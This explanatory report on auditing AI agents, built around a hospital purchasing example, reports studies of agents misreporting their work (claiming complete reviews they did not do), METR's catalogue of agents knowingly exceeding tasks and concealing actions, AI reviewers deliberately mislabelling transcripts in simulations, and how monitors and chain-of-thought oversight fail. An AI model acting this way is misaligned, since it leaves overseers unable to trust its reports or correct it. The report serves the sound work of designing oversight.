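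The hospital can check the supplier rule without a language model. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the name of the shipping company with the list of approved suppliers for all 10,000 orders in seconds, and they will give the same answer every time. But Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent logs that records with the same structure can have different meanings. If the "supplier" field contains the manufacturer in one system and the marketplace in another, the code will compare the wrong names and report no violations.

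### Why rare violations produce so many false alarms

Not every rule is so easy to put into code. Suppose the hospital uses a reviewing model as a detector, and that it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags only 1% of good orders. That sounds excellent. But on a normal day there are 9,999 good orders, and 1% of them is about 100. The detector therefore raises about 100 false alarms a day for one real violation. The probability that a flagged order is really a violation is

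0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0094

or slightly less than 1%. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common violations are to begin with. If one order in ten were a violation, the same detector would flag 950 bad orders and 90 good ones, and more than nine in ten of its alarms would be right. A supplier who advertises a detector as "95% accurate" has therefore told the hospital very little about what its clerks will see.

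The detector is still very useful. A clerk who reads the 100 or so orders it flags has a 95% chance of finding the bad one, compared with 1% if she read 100 orders picked at random. At five minutes an order, this takes her a little over eight hours, so the hospital needs one full-time reader instead of ten full-time approvers. But nearly all the flagged orders are false alarms, and because she will find only about one violation a day, she may well stop looking carefully.

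The hospital can reduce the clerk's load by having a second model check the flagged orders more thoroughly. Suppose this model also recognises 95% of real violations but lets through only 5% of the false alarms. The clerk now gets about six orders a day, one of which is usually bad, but the two checks together catch 90% of violations instead of 95%. These figures assume that the two models make mistakes independently. If both treat anything sold through the marketplace as approved, the second check does not help detect unapproved items sold there.

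The share of violations that the detector misses is much harder to measure than the number of false alarms, which the clerk sees herself. The missed violations, one every 20 days on average, are among the 9,900 orders that go unflagged each day. If she read 100 unflagged orders at random every day, she would need more than five years, on average, to find one. The hospital could instead plant invented violations in the records and count how many the detector finds, as AI companies do with synthetic attacks. This gives an answer within days, but only for the kinds of violation that somebody thought to invent.

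### A summary and a list of exceptions

A summary of typical orders would leave out the bad order. A model that condenses the day's purchasing into one page would probably write that the agents bought gloves, drugs and bed linen from approved suppliers at slightly lower prices than last month. This would accurately describe 9,999 of the 10,000 orders but omit the one the board most needs to know about. Reporting the percentage of orders that followed the supplier rule wouldn't help either, because 99.99% rounds to 100.0%.

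Accountants have long used exception reports, which list every case that departs from a standard, however few there are. The hospital's board needs such a list alongside the summary. A model writing a summary focuses on common cases and can miss the rare ones that the list must include, so it's safer to produce the two separately than to ask one model for a summary that "also mentions any problems".

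An invented report for one day could look like this:

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Orders | 10,000 in the log; 10,003 on the suppliers' invoices |
| Coverage | The detector read 9,996 transcripts; four were missing |
| Flags | The detector flagged 101 orders; the second check cleared 95; a clerk read six and dismissed five |
| Exceptions | One: 200 boxes of gloves for 820 euros, shipped by a seller not on the approved list. Link to the record. The head of supplies is to reply by Friday |
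| Unresolved | Three invoices without an order in the log; four missing transcripts |
| Summary | Average prices 1% lower than last month; 12% of orders went through the marketplace, compared with 9% last month |

The rows on coverage and flags help readers interpret an empty exceptions list, which may mean that nothing went wrong, that the detector missed the violation, that the second check cleared it by mistake, or that nobody ran the detector that day. The counts let a reader rule out at least the last possibility. Unresolved items need their own row because a missing record doesn't show that a case had no problem. The link lets anyone who doubts the clerk's judgment open the transcript. These details are useful only if the reviewing models' reports are honest and competent, which is a separate problem.

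The board also needs the summary because some problems consist entirely of permitted actions. No rule forbids ordering through the marketplace, so the rise from 9% to 12% would never produce an exception. But the rise means that more of the hospital's supplies may come from sellers nobody has vetted, and the board can act on that before the next violation.

The number of exceptions can mislead a board about how well things are going if that number depends on how much people have time to read. According to Mint, the 50 or so transcripts a week that reach people at Anthropic are the highest-priority cases. If the size of the staff determines that number, it will stay near 50 even if the number of serious cases doubles. The same applies to the hospital's clerk if she reads the six most suspicious orders each day, whatever the total. To track a trend, a board needs a measure that doesn't depend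 on the reviewers' capacity.

### How a trend becomes one number

Anthropic has tried to build such a measure for its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular figures on how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The research and development figure comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

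The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. At level AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would find a problem, work out what to do, build and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic's own models assigned the levels, using internal records such as messages on Slack, its workplace chat service.

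The published number, 26%, is the share of the measured work that reached AL4. According to Mint, none of the work reached AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people. If 1,000 pieces of work counted equally, 260 would be at AL4, at least 640 at AL3, and fewer than 100 at lower levels. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, which seems wise because a person still supervises all of the AL4 work.

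A number like this depends heavily on what counts as a piece of work. Suppose AI leads 26 tasks out of 100. If those tasks take two hours each and the other 74 take ten, AI leads less than 7% of the hours. If its tasks take ten hours each and the others take two, it leads 64%. A reader therefore can't take 26% to mean that AI led a quarter of the working time, let alone a quarter of the progress.

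The cut-off between two levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a team gave its agents slightly more general instructions each month, its work might count as AL3 for most of the year and then move to AL4 almost at once. The index would rise from nearly zero to a large share, while the average level rose by less than one step.

Another problem is that a model did the rating. Business Today reports that Anthropic names the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk, along with the lack of standard methods. A model might give AI too much credit, for example because an agent's Slack message describes its own part in detail and leaves out the hour an engineer spent working out what to ask for. It might also give AI too little credit if engineers write about the agents' work as their own. Nobody can tell from the index alone which error is larger.

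If the rating model had always been generous, often mistaking AL3 for AL4, it should have found more than 1% in February as well. So a constant bias probably can't explain the whole rise, unless there was very little borderline work that month. The rise could be better explained by a newer rating model applying the scale differently, or by agents starting to write many of the messages that the rating model reads. The share probably did rise a lot, but it is much less certain that it rose to 26%.

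Human ratings would be a useful check, but they have problems too. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI research and development part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's model. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, the framing and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Asking engineers how much of the work Claude leads would run into the same difficulty. A better check might be for outsiders to rate a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

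Measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion about who led what would also help. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a range of them, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. That share should rise if AI is replacing researchers' work, though it would also rise if computer chips became more expensive. The accompanying post adds records of how researchers divide their time, and points out that no single metric tracks automation perfectly but several can make up for each other's weaknesses.

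Anthropic's figures on computing power have different weaknesses. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Machines can count computing time fairly exactly, but someone has to decide what counts as safety work. Anthropic calls the figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The figures also come from a single week in July, so they don't show a trend.

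The index also can't show how much faster the research is going. If AI led 26% of the working hours and cut them to zero while the other 74% stayed the same, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, an outside evaluator using a different method, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because AI can also speed up work that it doesn't lead, and a company can speed up for reasons other than AI.

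METR's finding is valuable because METR saw internal data, interviewed staff, and did not depend on the index. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of both reports can see that the company and an outside group agree on the direction, but they can't recalculate either number.

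The hospital's board will face a smaller version of the same problem whenever its supplier replaces the reviewing model. It could keep 200 old transcripts that two staff members have rated by hand, and have each new model rate them before the switch. If the new model finds more violations in them than the previous model did, the board should expect the monthly figure to jump even if the agents behave as before.

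## Can AI systems be trusted to report on themselves and on each other?

The hospital's daily report is based largely on text that AI systems wrote. The purchasing agent gives reasons for its steps in its chain of thought and writes a short summary of its work at the end of each run. A reviewing model then reports whether anything looks wrong. A hash chain will preserve all of this text unchanged, including any false statements.

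### What agents report about their own work

After the glove order, the agent's closing report might read "200 boxes ordered from an approved supplier, delivery confirmed". Researchers test such reports by comparing them with the transcript. They have mostly done this with programming agents, because it is easy to check whether an agent opened a file or ran a program.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review that the agent's own record contradicted or didn't mention the gap. Runs with an overclaiming report were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted than runs in which the agent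 touched every file. Silence counts as misleading because readers expect a report to mention skipped work. If the hospital's agent skips the supplier check and doesn't mention it, the board will assume that the check took place.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well programming agents build other agents, found nine closing reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed completion. In several cases the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, Qwen3.6 said that its web-research agent had been validated and that every citation led to a source, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so few reports the true share of false admissions could still be more than 10%. Even so, it makes sense for a reviewer to believe an agent that admits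 a problem and to check one that reports success.

These reports also mislead people in everyday use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of trouble with agents and found 679 cases, or 10.3%, in which an agent misrepresented what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported otherwise. The percentage is a share of complaints, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how many ordinary runs end this way.

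Many of these errors may be due to carelessness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers more serious cases, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR compiled the catalogue for its Frontier Risk Report on February and March 2026 and has continued to update it. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

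The catalogue can't show how often agents deceive people, because METR picked incidents that were interesting or well described. METR took 18 from its own tests of models' capabilities, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions, and 24 from public documents. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which report test results for new models. That may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors.

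In the 44 incidents it catalogued, METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and it concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging, but an incident in which an agent had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

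Newer models seem to report more honestly. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that 4.6% of its summaries of programming work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, an outside digest of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, also lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Both accounts are second-hand, and the tests are Anthropic's own. The overclaiming study's figures are higher, but they don't contradict these results because they cover only runs in which the agent had left something undone. Even at a rate of 4.6%, the hospital would receive 460 dishonest closing reports a day.

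The hospital can avoid relying on many of these claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes earlier research by Tang and colleagues, who recommend tying an agent's status reports to the commands it ran, the changes it made and checks of the system's actual state. For the glove order, software could fill in the supplier, price and delivery status from the ordering system's log. The agent would write only what isn't in the log, such as why it chose that offer.

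### Training a model to confess

Developers can also try to make the agent's own account more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output after its answer, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

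During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep what it gained from the bad behaviour.

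In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It then wrote in its confession that it had not followed this instruction.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI gives a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of violations that go unconfessed is higher, and depends on how often the model misbehaved:

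share of violations unconfessed = 0.044 / share of cases with a violation

The model failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke instructions in half the cases, or 22% if it broke them in a fifth of the cases.

OpenAI also tested the effect of poor scoring by training a model with a weaker, easily fooled model scoring both its answers and its confessions. The answers fooled the weaker model more often as their true accuracy fell, but the confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a consistent false one. This seems plausible when the evidence is in the transcript, but less so when the scorer has no way to check the account. OpenAI describes this explanation as a key assumption and the work as a proof of concept that used little computing power.

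Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model rarely hid violations deliberately, but the hospital also needs to catch honest mistakes. Its purchasing agent saw an approved marketplace on an approved list, so it may sincerely report that it followed the supplier rule. Confessions can reveal violations that the agent recognised, but the board needs another check to find those it missed.

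### The chain of thought as evidence

An agent writes its closing report for a reader, after the work is done. It writes its chain of thought earlier, often while deciding what to do, so the chain of thought is better evidence of why it acted. If the reasoning before the glove order reads "approved manufacturers out of stock, marketplace has the same item", the reviewer has a lead on the agent's reason for the order, which an invoice would not show.

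But the written reasoning is only part of the calculation that leads to an action. Something the agent read can change its choice without appearing in that reasoning. To test for this, researchers change something in the agent's input and measure whether its behaviour changes. They then measure whether a monitor reading the chain of thought can infer the corresponding change in the reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) takes this intervention method from earlier work by Guan and colleagues. The hospital could run the glove order twice in a test system, once with a line on the offer page praising a particular seller. If the agent switches to that seller but writes only about price both times, its written reasoning is poor evidence of whether the praise influenced it.

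*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates that a model's written reasoning can't always be trusted, even where the model can't reach its answer without writing it down. For instance, an agent might need to write out a comparison of twelve offers to find the cheapest, and still not mention what made it leave out a thirteenth. By the paper's standard, the text can omit details of the calculation, but a monitor must be able to tell whether a given factor was among the key ones.

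Interpretability techniques examine a model's internal calculations. *Section 4a* reports that they regularly found signs of rule violation and concealment in Claude Mythos Preview while it was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed none. A hospital that buys a model through a supplier usually can't run such tests.

The chain of thought is also more useful for monitoring some models than others. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, although DiffusionGemma wrote less than the comparable Gemma model and was about as easy to monitor. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model was harder to monitor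 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That makes other test results harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest. But if the flags depended partly on the models' reasoning text, some of the difference could be because Astra's text revealed less. OpenAI later added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

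Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending its architecture until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

For now, the hospital should save the agent's chain of thought, but give more weight to signs of wrongdoing in it than to their absence. If the agent writes that a seller is unapproved and then orders from that seller, that is strong evidence that it knowingly broke the rules. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, and it becomes weaker if the agent's supplier switches to a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

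### How well one model reviews another

A reviewing model at least has no part in the work it checks, but its accuracy depends on the agent it is checking. In an experiment from its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had agents pursue a second task alongside their assigned one and asked another model to flag when they did. How often the reviewing model succeeded depended on the relative strength of the two models. The hospital should therefore test its old reviewing model again if it upgrades its purchasing agents.

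How often AI models agree with human judgment varies a lot between tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and each model disagreed with their majority on 28% to 36% of the items in the main dataset. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on clear-cut cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right in 91% to 93% of cases on a general benchmark but in only 71%, on average, on a set of comparisons about safety. Neither test included anything like the supplier rule, so the hospital needs to measure agreement on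 its own orders.

Models also tend to be lenient towards models like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models, without showing them the correct answers. They measured how similar each pair was in its mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement that two models would show by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, the basic calculation is

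similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If they actually agree in 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues use also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account how probable the model considered each answer.

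All nine AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. More accurate models also tend to resemble the judges, but similarity and score were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model got more of the same questions right in multiple-choice form (51% compared with 41%).

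A judge that shares an agent's false belief will mark the agent's mistake as correct, even if it doesn't favour the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this same mechanism when judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. If the hospital's agent and its reviewer both assume that every seller on an approved marketplace is approved, the reviewer will pass the glove order for the same reason that the agent placed it.

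An AI reviewer may also give a wrong verdict on purpose. Anthropic describes simulations in which models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The company stresses that these were not real-world incidents and treats them as early warnings. Such a reviewer would be hard to catch from its verdicts alone, which is another reason to keep the transcripts.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than it seems to

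Suppose the hospital has two models read every order and investigates if either raises a flag. Each misses 10% of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss the same violation in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they tend to miss the same ones, the joint miss rate is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

where p is each model's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the two models always fail together. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small, openly available models, and 0.56 among the three more capable ones. At one violation a day, the hospital would get these results:

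| Correlation of errors | Violations that both models miss | Missed in a year, out of 365 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | about 4 |
| 0.21 (small open models) | 2.9% | about 11 |
| 0.56 (three capable models) | 6.0% | about 22 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10% | about 37 |

The two middle rows are only illustrations, because the correlations come from choosing between responses rather than finding violations. But they show how far assuming independence can mislead a board, which might expect to miss four violations a year and actually miss 22.

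Using models from different companies to check each other may not help much, because they often make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers, but the researchers haven't established why.

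Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost always. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges.

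Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because good judges will be marked wrong together if an item is ambiguous or its official answer is mistaken. Kohli adjusted for difficulty using how much the human labellers disagreed, but this explained only a small part of the shortfall in the main dataset. Hard questions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the adjustment can't rule out items on which most of the hundred people were wrong.

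*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all judges produces no disagreement between them. Someone who only compares reviewers therefore can't detect it. If the glove order is bad and both of the hospital's models approve it, their agreement looks the same as it would for a good order.

### The case for using AI reviewers anyway

Even the pessimistic rows of the table are much better than having no reviewer. Without one, the hospital would miss all 365 violations unless someone came across them by chance. With one reviewing model it would miss about 37, and adding a second with a correlation of 0.56 would catch another 14 or 15 of those. People can't read every order, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gives little reason to think they would do better if they tried.

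The hospital can also test a reviewing model far more thoroughly than a clerk, because the model can reread the same hand-rated orders and planted violations as often as needed. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that several judges share. The test remains informative only if the hospital keeps those examples out of the agents' and reviewers' training.

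If the hospital adds a second check, it should choose one that is likely to fail in different ways from the first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of capable models and small open models, but the small models were right only about two times in three. In their main test, a majority vote of the three capable models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. A small model can still be useful if the hospital investigates every flag instead of taking a vote, though the model will probably raise many more false alarms.

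For the supplier rule, ordinary code that looks up the shipping company on the approved list is a better second check, because it doesn't rely on a language model's assumption about marketplaces. The patient-data rule has no simple test like this, so a person should also read a random sample of the messages that both models cleared. Reading 20 messages a day, at five minutes each, would take her less than two hours. She would seldom find a rare leak this way, but she could notice a type of disclosure that both models routinely clear and add examples of it to the test set.

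## Can a non-specialist judge what the report says?

The clerk who reads the hospital's flagged orders and the board that gets a one-page report on them know more about hospitals than about AI. Researchers have only begun to test how well such people can check an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that most work on the subject is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The participants in the most detailed recent studies were also mostly programmers and technology company employees, who probably find checking easier than a hospital board would.

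### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory work. They give an agent a task, let it run, and then examine the output and the logs. They know the subject and wrote the task themselves, which are advantages few reviewers have.

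Some errors are hard to see. In one task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Python numbers video frames from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. Each label may then describe the wrong moment, even though the code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, see enough of what it did, have real control over it, and can intervene in time. In the systems they observed, companies mostly provided ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and neglected the knowledge and visibility a user needs to decide when to press it. The user may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure caused by other people's decisions.

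They recommend that companies building agents let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain the controls properly, and choose what to show according to the reader and the task. They say organisations that use agents should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent or demand a rerun, spread the work across individuals, teams and management, and agree in advance what counts as an incident. The advice is sensible, but such fieldwork can show how errors get past people but not how often this happens. Passi also co-wrote the article with Dhanorkar, so the two works are not independent.

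In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% wanted more transparency about what the agent does, 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed, and 57.9% wanted lasting information such as audit logs. One interviewee wanted every command logged somewhere as an audit trail.

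But 42.1% said that they sometimes shorten or skip their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The two answers are compatible if people want a record mainly for when something goes wrong. A hospital shouldn't assume that anyone reads a log just because staff asked for one. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share may well be higher.

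### How many errors reviewers find

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The researchers told participants beforehand that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. In a third of the tasks, they had the agent produce code with an error that the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 errors, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Tasks took them an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

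Participants went beyond the mandatory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the error, and in five of those they misread it. One program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Running it again on ordinary charges would never reveal this error, but running it on a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

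*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 technology company employees each. The agent, part of a Microsoft research system called Magentic-UI, searches the web and leaves a step-by-step account with screenshots. In the first study, participants used it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

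In the third study, participants had about five minutes to judge each answer from a finished run. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply that participants using the ordinary display recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers.

The hospital's clerk also has five minutes per order. Her two reviewing models together pass about 90% of violations on to her. If she recognised those at the same rate as the study's participants, the hospital would catch 0.90 × 13/24, or about 49%, of its violations. She would probably do better on the glove order, where she only has to compare a company name with a list. Judging whether a message identifies a patient is more like the tasks in the study.

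### Too much to read, day after day

Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need half an hour to read the messages for this one question.

A half-page report removes most of that reading, but the board still has to stay attentive every day. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers call this result suggestive. Similarly, a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

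Feedback may help people catch more errors. After three tasks, participants in the programming study saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence barely changed. Every few months, the hospital could give its clerk and board members a practice report with invented violations, then show them what they had missed.

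### Reports that read well

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks, but participants' explanations support it. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process looked reasonable. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a purchasing report that lists checking stock, comparing offers and confirming the supplier's status, because these steps sound right even if the agent carried out one of them badly.

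*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, found that they relied on surface features of an explanation, such as quotes, although other features better predicted whether the AI was right. Yet the AI misled them in only 1.7% of the cases in which their own first answer was correct. People seem fairly hard to mislead when they already have a correct answer, but a board reading a report on 10,000 orders has no answer of its own.

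AI systems can also be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. There is no correct amount to donate, so the donation result measures how much the AI influenced people, not whether it left them better informed. Nothing suggests that the hospital's reviewing model is trying to persuade anyone, but the board can't treat being convinced by the report as evidence that it is accurate.

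A better test is whether the report would have been worded differently if the system had behaved worse. "More than 99.9% of orders followed the rules" can be true whether there was one violation or nine.

### Knowledge of the subject

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the beginners were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents had no detectable connection with success. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result makes sense because the errors were in the code, and people who understood code could see them.

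This suggests that the hospital's most useful reviewer is someone who knows purchasing. The head of supplies may not know how a language model works, but he will know that marketplaces pass orders on to other sellers. However, he is responsible for the supplier list, so someone else with the same knowledge should judge the glove order.

Experts can sometimes turn their knowledge into a check that other people can use. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher first looks at a graph of the fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions when it walks. Anyone can see whether the two lines alternate once he has explained why they should. The graph doesn't reveal labels that are off by one frame, so the laboratory needs other checks. At the hospital, a column naming the company that shipped the goods would provide a similar check.

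In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds, though they were approving actions beforehand rather than judging a report afterwards. One group could write rules in advance about what an agent was always or never allowed to do, but for 114 of 140 rules they chose "ask me" instead. The agents then carried out 148 actions that went beyond the users' requests, and people had approved 133 of them. The study had no comparison group of specialists, so it can't show that people approved these actions because they lacked knowledge. It does show that asking people for permission gives them little protection if they approve most of what they see.

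### Bad decisions with good results

Suppose the gloves from the unapproved seller arrive the same afternoon and are excellent. The board may see the order as good work by the agent because the gloves turned out well, which psychologists call outcome bias.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that knowing how a decision turned out affects how people judge it. In five studies, students read about decisions other people had made under uncertainty, such as medical treatments and gambles for money, and learned the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had had. Depending on the study, they rated the quality of the thinking, the person's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They gave better ratings when the result was good, even though those who were asked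 said it shouldn't influence their judgment.

The biology laboratory almost made this mistake with an agent. The agent had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the result was within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method could give a badly wrong answer on another set of flies.

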